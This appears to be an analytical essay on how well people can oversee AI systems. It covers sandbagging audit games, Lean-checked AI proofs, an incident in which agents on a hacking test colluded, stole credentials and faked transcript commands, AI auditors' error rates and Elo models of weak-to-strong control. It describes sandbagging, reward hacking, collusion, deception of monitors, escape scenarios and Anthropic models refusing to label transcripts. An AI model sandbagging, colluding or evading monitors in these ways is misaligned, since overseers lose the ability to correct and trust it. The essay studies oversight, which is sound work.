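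Tools helped least on the models that hid their behaviour best. On the most difficult group, the agent was less successful with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their groups most resembles a future model that conceals its aims, and they recommend testing tools on all of the groups.

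These results are for one fairly small AI model, not for people. A human auditor might remember to use a tool, or recognise enthusiasm when reading about it, but might also get tired after the first fifty transcripts. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every tool an overseer has will help.

### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute in which a team of people ran into similar trouble. Sandbagging means that a model hides its abilities during a test. It matters because developers decide on safeguards partly by testing whether a model can do dangerous things.

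A red team prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three were honest, but some had strange habits that could look suspicious, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A blue team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts with the help of AI tools, tried different prompts, and used probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. If a model does much better after training on a single example, it probably already had the ability.

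The last two columns show how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test, with odd habits | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

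Under the game's rules, the blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. It would have been right about three if it had called every model honest. After the first phase, the team was confident that only one of the five models, Cedar, should be deployed.

Cedar was hard to catch because its trainers had taught it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The probes pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms, so the team didn't rely on them. This resembles the tool-to-agent gap, except that the team had a better reason for not acting on the correct alarm, because they couldn't tell it from the false ones without knowing the answers.

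Training was the most useful tool. Training on one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on the tests in question. The team ran out of time before trying it on Oak's test, but later analysis suggests it would have exposed Oak too. However, training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been.

Taylor and colleagues therefore distinguish detecting sandbagging from removing it. A developer who wants to know what a model can do could train it on correct examples before every test, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. Pelrine could use a flaw without the tool that discovered it, but the flaw still had to be discovered. This training could fix sandbagging that nobody has detected, if it also works on models that learned to sandbag in other ways. That is uncertain, because an artificial secret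 trigger may be easier to overcome than a strategy the model developed itself.

The game involved a single blue team, which the red team was trying to fool, so the score doesn't estimate how often real audits fail. But it shows that 240 hours of work by people with good tools and direct access to a model can end in the wrong answer.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

One confirmed failure is enough to prove a flaw, however strange the search that produced it. Once someone has captured KataGo's ring of stones, for example, we know that KataGo doesn't handle rings safely. But a single failure doesn't show how often the flaw matters in normal use, and KataGo still wins almost all ordinary games against people.

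Automated adversaries help people find failures only if those failures can be confirmed. The rules of Go determine who won, and Ziegler and colleagues had people check whether a text described an injury. The blue team had no such check and wrongly identified three models as sandbagging.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model is as likely as not to have a hidden flaw. An audit would discover the flaw 58% of the time if it existed, the best average rate in *AuditBench*, and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to:

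(0.5 × 0.42) / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) ≈ 30%

It falls only to 44% when the rate is 22%, the average for the hardest models. Both figures overstate the audit's reliability, because the *AuditBench* agent had ten guesses and someone who knew the answer marked them.

Repeating the same search often helps less than changing it. One *AuditBench* model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 15 of 16 with one of the tools that sent many varied prompts. A dozen failed runs with chat alone would have looked like a thorough search. Similarly, the Go program that had been through nine rounds of attacks could beat every earlier adversary, but those wins did not reveal that a new adversary could beat it.

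A failed search can measure how much effort it takes to find a failure. Ziegler and colleagues used the time people needed to find another failure as a sign of how reliable their classifier was, and Tseng and colleagues used the computing power needed to train a winning adversary. An auditor can support the claim that "nobody found a failure in 500 hours with these tools and this access." But that claim only describes the searches people have tried, and one that takes less effort may exist. People played against KataGo for about three years without exploiting the ring, and the adversary that eventually did couldn't beat an amateur.

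## When can a person rely on a tool whose work they cannot check?

People can safely rely on work they haven't checked if something simpler than the work would expose its errors. Mathematicians now have the proof checker Lean for this. People who use AI to investigate other AI systems increasingly depend on its help, but they mostly have nothing comparable to check it.

### A proof that nobody has to read

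On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. On a cube, you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. According to the conjecture, the number of edges needed on any polytope is at most a fixed polynomial in its numbers of sides and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls trying to settle the question in 2010 with an online group of mathematicians.

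Faisal reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (2026) that the AI's paper is 57 pages long. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Huiberts admits to not having looked at the proof, but believes the result because it comes with a Lean certificate.

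Lean is a programming language in which people and AIs can write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Lean turns each proof into a long series of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step is wrong or missing.

A reader therefore has to trust only that the theorem's statement means what it seems to mean and that the kernel works. The AI that found the proof could be careless or even dishonest, and the kernel would still reject a false step. The reader has to read only the statement and its definitions, which may fit on a page or two, even if the proof grows from 57 pages to 5,000. A bigger capability gap between the AI and the reader doesn't make this harder either, whereas in a debate, more capable debaters can give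 the judge more misleading arguments.

Huiberts was not deferring to OpenAI's model, because the Lean certificate is an independent reason to think the result is right.

### What the certificate leaves open

Lean doesn't check whether a statement is the one its author intended. If someone defined "polytope" so loosely that it included shapes in two separate pieces, the Hirsch conjecture would be trivially false, because no walk along the edges would connect the pieces. Lean would accept a proof that this version is false, but the proof would not apply to the real conjecture. Even a correct definition can mislead a newcomer. In Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero.

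The same problem affects Irving's idea of replacing human judgments with formal specifications. If a specification for sorting customer records required only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that deleted every record would pass.

A certificate may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, based on a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists. The six accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The papers also reach the main result by two routes, only one of which has a Lean proof. Morrison, who helped develop the methods behind the other route,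 joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense". Morrison has started writing one and invited others to have their AIs work on it.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that readers also need to run some tests when an AI has written the Lean code. For example, they can have Lean list every axiom behind a theorem, which can reveal that the author assumed the difficult part. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically run such tests on the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. The kernel can be wrong too. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a proof of something false, and an AI rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to exploit one.

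These gaps are small compared with having no certificate at all. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without any because of a sign error. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

A Lean proof also doesn't show how much a result matters. Huiberts thinks the Hirsch disproof has limited practical relevance, partly because the smallest polytope it constructs has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Huiberts got that figure by asking an AI, so it deserves less trust than the theorem, even though both appear in the same post.

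### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

Questions about why an AI behaved as it did can rarely be turned into a statement that Lean could check. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

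Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Albergotti (2026, *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*) estimates that the transcripts alone contained as much text as 10,000 novels. At eight hours per novel, one person would need about 40 working years to read them.

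The investigators therefore used AI agents running on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the analysis. The agents' work cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided, and ran to well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could, but say they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent in practice".

The investigators warn that some of the agents' work was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice either error for some time. They believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

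The analysis agents also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because, as Albergotti recounts, the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

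The investigators also could not rule out that their analysis agents were lying. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have. One online reader objected that the method would fail completely against models that really were scheming together.

In a post on X, Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were investigating, but their work was still unreliable. A single agent could read only a tiny fraction of the material and struggled to get useful analysis from the agents it delegated to. The investigators learned several key parts of the story only on their third visit.

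Some of the evidence was false. The attacking agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained these fake commands. The ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more ambitious fake could mislead even a perfect analyst. Careful reasoning from a transcript doesn't help if the transcript describes the wrong thing, and the same is true of the statement of a theorem.

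Greenblatt thinks incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is improving at helping people understand them. This incident was easier to understand than future ones may be, because the agents reasoned in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than people.

### AI auditors on transcripts with known answers

The investigators didn't know how often their analysis agents were wrong, because nobody had an answer key for the incident. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on METR transcripts that people had already labelled. The auditors looked for sandbagging and for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task's scoring.

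An auditor gives each transcript a suspicion score, and the user sets the score that triggers an alarm. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. They easily caught an agent that had edited the scoring function so that it always passed. But false alarms increased as Hall and Thompson came closer to catching every case. They concluded that these auditors were not practical when users need to catch nearly all bad behaviour, but were extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

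A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but its cost depends on how rare the misbehaviour is. Suppose an auditor with the 80% detection rate reads 100,000 transcripts:

| Share of transcripts with sandbagging | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

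In the last row, a person who spent ten minutes checking each alarm would need about 850 hours to confirm 80 cases and would never see the 20 that the tool missed. A lower threshold would catch some of those 20 but increase the hours of checking.

Estimating how common sandbagging is doesn't require anyone to read all the alarms. If the auditor flags a share *r* of the transcripts, then:

estimated share with sandbagging = (r − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

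In the first row, the auditor flags 12.5% of transcripts, and the formula gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%, which is correct.

This works well only when the behaviour is fairly common. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 5.1%, but the user believes it is 5%. The estimate in the first row barely changes, from 10% to 10.1%, but the estimate in the last row more than doubles, from 0.1% to 0.23%. So when misbehaviour is rare, an auditor may be unreliable even for the job Hall and Thompson recommend it for, unless someone has measured its error rates very precisely.

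The measured rates may also not apply to real incidents. The sandbagging examples mostly came from models that researchers had told to underperform. People labelled the transcripts, so misbehaviour too subtle for them to notice would not count as a miss.

Hall and Thompson also tried two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt might have worked, but a tool can still be unavailable for reasons the overseer didn't expect.

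### Who checks the checker?

If people need an AI to check another AI, they seem to need something to check the checking AI too. Adding a third AI only moves the problem, because someone then has to check the third. If the chain ends with an AI that nobody has checked, every earlier check depends on that AI being right.

A chain of tools checking other tools can end safely with one simple enough for people to check directly. With the proof assistant Lean, for example, people can inspect the kernel once, rerun proofs with separately written checkers, and then use it for any number of theorems. An older, weaker AI can't be inspected this way, because nobody can read through its billions of parameters to see what it will do. There may be better reasons to trust its motives than a newer AI's, but it may also miss more.

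METR's investigation shows how easily a simple tool can come to depend on an AI's work. The investigators sorted the message board's entries with text-matching rules, which are ordinary software. But analysis agents had written the details of most of the rules, and the investigators were not fully confident that the rules did what they had asked for. A person could at least read such a rule and try it on examples, which is much easier than checking an AI's impression of a million messages.

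Transluce, the organisation that makes Docent, wants to extend this advantage to harder questions. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes an assistant that would turn a question about a model's behaviour into a short Python program and find cases that satisfy the program. A person could then run the program to confirm those cases. Transluce would train the assistant on the results of many experiments on the model being overseen.

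Take the question of when a model sandbags. Steinhardt's example program does the following:

1. It takes a description of a kind of task, such as moderately difficult coding.
2. An AI writes 20 tasks that fit the description.
3. The overseen model does each task twice, once with a label saying that it is a safety evaluation and once without.
4. Another AI rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10.
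5. The program reports sandbagging if the unlabelled answers score more than 1.5 points higher on average.

The assistant's job is to find kinds of task that make the program report sandbagging. This may take great skill, but a person can confirm what it finds just by rerunning the program.

The rerun matters because a long search will also find coincidences. Suppose the model never sandbags, and its ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two averages of 20 ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.63 points, so a gap of more than 1.5 points would occur for about 0.9% of task types. An assistant that tried 1,000 types would find about nine false examples. If a person reran the program on those nine with fresh tasks, probably none would show the gap again.

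Steinhardt writes that the assistant's training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running a program always reveals what it outputs. People can still be wrong about what that output means. The example relies on one AI to write the tasks and another to rate the answers, and a model might recognise a test from subtler clues than a label. The proposal assumes that such programs can express any well-defined oversight question. Someone still has to decide whether a 1.5-point gap is what they mean by "sandbagging", just as a mathematician has to decide whether a Lean statement expresses the right conjecture. The approach is still progress, because a person can examine and argue about a 12-line program more easily than an AI's unexplained verdict.

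### Spot checks and the errors they miss

A person can also end the chain by checking a random sample of the tool's work. If the person checks 300 verdicts and finds no errors, the tool's error rate is probably below 1%, since a tool with a 1% error rate would give 300 correct verdicts in a row only about 5% of the time. The person doesn't need to understand how the tool works, but must be able to recognise an error. Someone who notices just half of the errors could conclude only that the error rate is below about 2%.

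Wijk and colleagues could check some parts of their agents' work much better than others:

| What the analysis agents had to work out | How the investigators could check it |
|---|---|
| Which agent wrote a message | They sampled 100 messages, and an analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action |
| When an action took place | They hid about 139,000 known times, and the typical estimate was 12 seconds off |
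| Which transcripts contained fake commands | They came across fakes that the agents had missed, but didn't know how many remained |
| What an agent was trying to do | They read selected passages, which were hard to interpret without the surrounding context |

The first two tasks have definite answers. A person may need days to find out who wrote a message but can confirm a proposed answer by looking at one passage. No passage settles what an agent's motives are, and motives matter most for deciding whether it is dangerous.

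Even the timestamp test was less reassuring than it looks. Known times tend to occur close together, so most of the hidden ones had other known times nearby. Where known times were scarce, some estimates were much worse, and one was nine hours off. The investigators recognised this and asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Among those they had estimated, the errors were a few minutes at most.

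A spot check can find omissions only if it samples the raw material. Someone who checks 100 claims in an AI's report may find that all of them are true and never discover that the report leaves out the most important event. Wijk and colleagues drew their sample of 100 messages from the message board itself, so they could estimate how much of the agents' activity was missing from their transcripts.

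Random samples are unlikely to catch rare disasters. If an AI auditor approves one sabotaged program among 100,000 harmless ones, a person who checks 300 approvals at random has about a 0.3% chance of seeing it. A deceptive auditor could behave perfectly except in the few cases that mattered to its goals. Spot checks can therefore justify relying on a tool for estimates and routine sorting, where an occasional error does little harm, but they give little reason to rely on it to stop deliberate sabotage.

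### Why a second AI may not help

Overseers can also compare the verdicts of several tools, but this helps less when the tools miss the same cases. Suppose two auditing tools each miss 20% of sandbagging. If their misses are independent, only 4% of cases will get past both. But if half of each tool's misses, or 10% of all cases, are ones that no tool of this kind can detect, and the other misses are independent, about 11% will get past both. Adding a third tool will reduce this only to about 10%. Each extra tool also adds its own false alarms.

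Related models often share blind spots. In the studies of debate and human–AI judging, copies of a model tended to miss the same errors, and so, to a lesser degree, did models from different companies. The METR investigation gives only one example, in which the second analysis agent made the first agent's lenient account of the stolen credentials even more lenient. Someone who treated the two agents as independent would have become more confident in a misleading account.

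Copies may share aims as well as errors. Of 533 agents active on the message board before and during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had tried to alert a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. Nobody had assigned these agents to watch each other, so an agent with that job might behave differently. But it would be unwise to assume that one copy will report another just because they run separately.

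Hall and Thompson have not yet tested whether an AI is more lenient towards models from its own company. If it is, an auditor from a competitor would be a better choice. But models from different companies may be trained on much of the same text, so they may also make the same errors. Tools that work in different ways are more promising. For example, a network monitor that the agent cannot control might reveal an unauthorised connection even if every AI that read the transcript accepted the agent's account.

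Overseers can test whether two auditors' errors are independent by planting known failures and counting how many both auditors miss. If each auditor misses 20 of 100 planted failures, about four shared misses would suggest that their errors are independent, and close to 20 would show that the second auditor adds almost nothing.

### How reliance wears down the overseer

All of these methods eventually depend on a person who can read a specification, recognise an error or interpret a disagreement between tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using and overseeing AI agents weakens these abilities.

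Their argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. AI agents also produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and they request permission so often that people get used to approving and stop paying attention. Experienced programmers start to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Beginners may never develop the skills to judge the work. If developers then train new models on the approvals of inattentive people, the models could learn from those people's mistakes.

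The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research on automation, but for AI agents they rely partly on early studies and self-reports. Bodkin and colleagues cite more direct evidence from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Using AI impaired their understanding and ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly more efficient on average. This shows that AI can prevent people from gaining a skill, but it does not directly show that experts lose skills they already have.

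Fading skills also make spot checks misleading. Suppose a tool gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, so that a sample of 300 contains 15 errors. A skilled reviewer who catches 80% of errors finds 12. After a few years of mostly approving the tool's work, the same reviewer catches only 20% and finds three. The tool's measured error rate has fallen from 4% to 1% because the reviewer misses more errors, even though the tool is no more accurate.

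Planting known errors in a sample of the tool's work would show what share of errors a reviewer misses. If the reviewer finds three real errors but catches only four of 20 planted ones, the sample probably contains about 15 real errors. The planted errors have to resemble the tool's own, which is difficult if nobody knows what those look like.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend designing AI agents around the needs of the person overseeing them. Agents could pause at important moments to encourage that person to think, and help them catch up on what has happened. Employers could rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and have them regularly practise doing the work themselves. Most of this would make agents slower to use, so companies racing to release products have an incentive to skip it.

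### Asking people to explain the work

Some people at AI companies already say they are losing track of their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Their comprehension audits, in which staff explain their work to an outsider without AI help, are meant to catch this before it spreads. The auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and holds something like a thesis defence. No single person has to know everything, but someone on the team must understand each key aspect.

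The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it. They must also know the main findings and the analysis behind them well. They don't have to explain a model's inner workings any better than the rest of the field can. If they can't show that they understand the work, they must pause it, and any release that depends on it, until they can. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases.

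Auditing a sample of projects would cost much less than having people review every line of code. It could also make people more careful between audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

A team could, however, explain every design decision in a project correctly and still miss three lines of sabotage. The audits also cover a model's inner workings the least, and a hidden objective would be hardest to find there. They would be more useful for oversight if auditors also planted a few flaws in each project and recorded how many the team found. That would show whether people who explain a project well also catch its errors.

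## How far does the choice of baseline move estimates of feasibility?

In a simple contest with a stronger model, an overseer's chance of success can range from 3% to 24%, depending only on which side has tools. In real oversight, a tool may add much more or less than this example assumes, or even make the overseer worse, and extra time can matter as much as extra tools.

### Four games with an AI on each side

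The 24% and 3% come from the Elo formula, which Engels and colleagues also used for their estimates. They wanted numbers because most claims about weak AIs overseeing strong ones had been qualitative, while the risks of other dangerous technologies are quantified. US regulators, for example, want a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage to stay below one in 10,000 per year.

In each of their four games, a Guard tries to stop a Houdini from getting past it:

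- **Mafia.** Five villagers (the Guards) play against one secret Mafia member (the Houdini), who eliminates a player each night. Each day the survivors discuss who it might be and vote someone out.
- **Debate.** Two Houdinis argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds. The Guard is the judge and can't see the source text.
- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini alters a working program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output on one input of the Houdini's choice. The Guard inspects the code five times, and the majority verdict counts.
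- **Wargames.** The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates and decides after five simulated months whether the AI got out.

A model's rating in one of these roles is its domain Elo, which measures skill at that game only. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected a graph of domain Elo against general ability to have three straight segments. Below some minimum general ability, a model can't play at all, so the line is flat. Above that minimum, domain Elo rises steadily with general ability. The line is flat again once there is nothing left to learn about the game, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. The researchers tested this on a simple counting game and found all three segments.

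The slope of the middle piece is how many points of skill a model gains for each extra point of general ability. It differed a lot between games and between roles:

| Game | Guards, as general ability rises | Houdinis, as general ability rises | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improve faster than Houdinis | Improve | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improve | Stay about level | 51.7% |
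| Backdoor Code | Improve slightly | Improve a lot | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improve | Stay about level | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the other results, but it is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

The 400-point figures are also extrapolations. The models' Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis beat the weakest Guards only about half the time. The fall to 10% therefore depends on the fitted lines holding beyond the last data point.

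These trends might not continue. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but no better at hiding it from the Guard, and their advantage stops growing once a model succeeds every time. But real attacks can spread across several files, which would make them harder to spot than these backdoors. Engels and colleagues say their backdoors were often obvious to humans, so a human Guard might have done better than the AI Guards, possibly without tools.

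### Chains of overseers

The success rates in the table are not for a single contest. They are for the best available chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and oversees a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so the chance that the chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each link:

p(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A longer chain has smaller gaps but more places to fail. Suppose that the final model is 400 points stronger than the first Guard, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The best length then depends on whether the game favours Guards:

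| Number of links | Even game | Game that gives Guards a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

In an even game, a Guard has a 50% chance against an equally strong Houdini, so no link can succeed more than half the time and adding links lowers the overall chance of success. If the game favours Guards, a second link helps, but by the fourth, the extra chances of failure outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps in strength between Guard and Houdini.

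If the first Guard is a person, their tools may strengthen only the first link. In the even game, the two-link chain succeeds 6% of the time without tools. If tools are worth 200 points, giving them to the person alone raises this to 12%, and giving them to both Guards raises it to 25%. An estimate for a chain therefore has to specify the tools at every link.

Multiplying the links also assumes that they fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other. An undetected flaw in the first model, for instance, could weaken every later check.

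### Adding 200 points for tools

The choice of baseline can change the estimate even for a single contest. An overseer rated 400 Elo points below the model it oversees has an expected score of 9%. Tools that add 200 points raise that score to 24%, but if the model also gains 200 points from the same tools, the score falls back to 9%.

| Gap before tools | Neither side has tools | Only the overseer gains 200 | Both gain 200 | Only the overseen model gains 200 |
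|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 64% | 36% | 15% |
| 400 | 9% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| 800 | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |

The choice of baseline matters most when the overseer and the AI are closely matched. An overseer who trails by 100 points will probably lose without tools and probably win with them, while one who trails by 800 points will almost certainly lose either way.

Giving the overseer and the model the same tools doesn't always help them equally. A search engine helps both, though a model that has already memorized most of what the search would find may gain less than a person does. Other tools help only the overseer, such as a network log that the model can't alter or a frozen copy of the model to practise against. An estimate that gives both sides "the same tools" should still leave these with the overseer, since the model can't use them against the overseer.

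The effect of shared tools also depends on the slopes in the four games, which measure how much each side's skill at the game rises with its general ability. Suppose that the tools raise each side's *general* ability by 200 points, and that the overseer starts 400 points behind in skill at the game. If the game resembles Debate, where Guards improve and Houdinis stay level, the tools could raise the overseer's chance of winning from 9% to 24%. If it resembles Backdoor Code, they could lower that chance. With invented slopes of 0.2 for the Guard (the overseer) and 1 for the Houdini (the model), the overseer gains 40 points and the model gains 200, so the gap widens to 560 and the overseer's chance falls to 4%.

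Whether the choice of baseline changes a decision depends on how reliable oversight has to be. Neither a 9% nor a 24% win rate would satisfy a regulator. To win 99% of contests, an overseer needs a lead of about 800 points, so one who starts 400 points behind needs tools that add about 1,200.

Tools still matter when an overseer is already reliable, though the gain looks small as a percentage. An overseer who wins 99% of contests has about an even chance of losing at least once in 69 contests. Another 200 points raises the success rate only to 99.7%, but it then takes about 217 contests for the chance of a loss to reach the same level. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring oversight by this number of contests, the "control half life", when a single failure would be permanent.

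### Why nobody should rely on the 200

The 200 points are an assumption, and experiments don't support any fixed figure. Elasky and colleagues tested pairs of models on programming problems. In two of the pairs, the stronger model alone solved 8.5 and 8.7 percentage points more problems than the judge alone. Adding an AI critic raised the judge's score by 14 points in the first pair but by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points in the second. With a simpler prompt, the 14-point gain fell to 7.3.

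A rough conversion to Elo points shows how widely the value of help varies. If odds means the number of right answers for each wrong one, then:

gain in points = 400 × log₁₀(odds with help / odds without help)

Applied to some of the earlier experiments, this gives:

| Experiment and type of help | Success without it | Success with it | Equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: a debate about a hidden story | 60% | 88% | +276 |
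| Sheshadri and colleagues: a second model that writes varied prompts | 35.5% | 58% | +160 |
| Bowman and colleagues: a chatbot, on exam questions | 57.2% | 75.4% | +144 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: a tool meant to make the model more honest | 35.5% | 22.3% | −113 |
| Shi and colleagues: an AI's suggested answers, where that AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | −140 |

These are not real Elo ratings, since a multiple-choice question isn't an opponent. The tasks also aren't comparable, and the auditor in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment was an AI. Some of the 144 points came from deferring to the chatbot, which wouldn't help if the chatbot were lying. Still, 200 is a generous guess on this evidence, and the negative figures show that the effect may not even be positive.

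### Oversight at a price

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that people often mistakenly treat oversight as all or nothing, imagining an AI whose actions no human could ever understand. He thought the more central case was an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could eventually understand, but at a cost too high to pay every time. In that case, better oversight methods improve quality for the same money.

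Suppose that AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's code each week, and that properly investigating one takes three hours. Ten reviewers with 30 hours each a week can investigate any 100 of the changes, or 1%. A tool that cut each investigation to 18 minutes would raise the share to 10%, and so would hiring 90 more reviewers.

The two solutions differ in speed. Shlegeris distinguishes too little throughput, where the budget doesn't cover enough reviews, from too much latency, where reviews arrive too late. Adding ninety reviewers improves throughput, but an agent waiting for permission to run a risky command still waits three hours, compared with 18 minutes with the faster tool.

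How much a developer can spend on judging each action also depends on how many judgments it needs. If stronger models learn more from each example, developers might train them on far fewer judgments and spend much more on each one. Shlegeris considered this an important open question. One commenter pointed to a paper in which larger models learned from less data, though in a setting with several agents.

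Another commenter asked what it would mean to understand a single action. If an AI solving a maze turns left, can anyone understand that turn without understanding the whole route? The replies gave the example of an AI that fixes a bug and submits its code for review. The reviewer needs to know what the change was for, how that part of the program works and what the AI tested. They also need to know how good the fix is and whether it does any harm, but not what the best possible fix would be. In the maze, a reviewer could probably ignore the individual turns and check where the AI ended up and how long it took.

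Shlegeris called for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it. Ziegler and colleagues' averages for the improved classifier, 44 minutes per failure without the highlighting tool and 26 with it, give some idea. If failures turn up at a constant rate, the chance of finding at least one is:

| Time allowed | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
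| 10 minutes | 20% | 32% |
| 30 minutes | 49% | 68% |
| 60 minutes | 74% | 90% |

With ten minutes, the tool adds 12 percentage points, but a contractor without it could match that by working seven more minutes. Fifty more minutes add 54 points. A claim that people "can" or "can't" find failures in this classifier means very little unless it includes the time limit.

Time can't replace every tool. An automated adversary found a flaw in KataGo that years of human play hadn't exposed. Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be so subtle that investigating one would exhaust a project's budget, making the investigation impossible in practice. One commenter who agreed with the quantitative view gave obfuscated arguments as a case where the difficulty is no longer purely about quantity.

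Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early models that aren't much smarter than people. A company that spent its whole budget checking a dangerous action by such a model seems very unlikely to miss it, but the action could quite plausibly get past the few minutes of review it actually receives. If so, a feasibility estimate should depend heavily on the planned review budget per action, which a comparison of abilities leaves out.

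### The assisted human keeps improving

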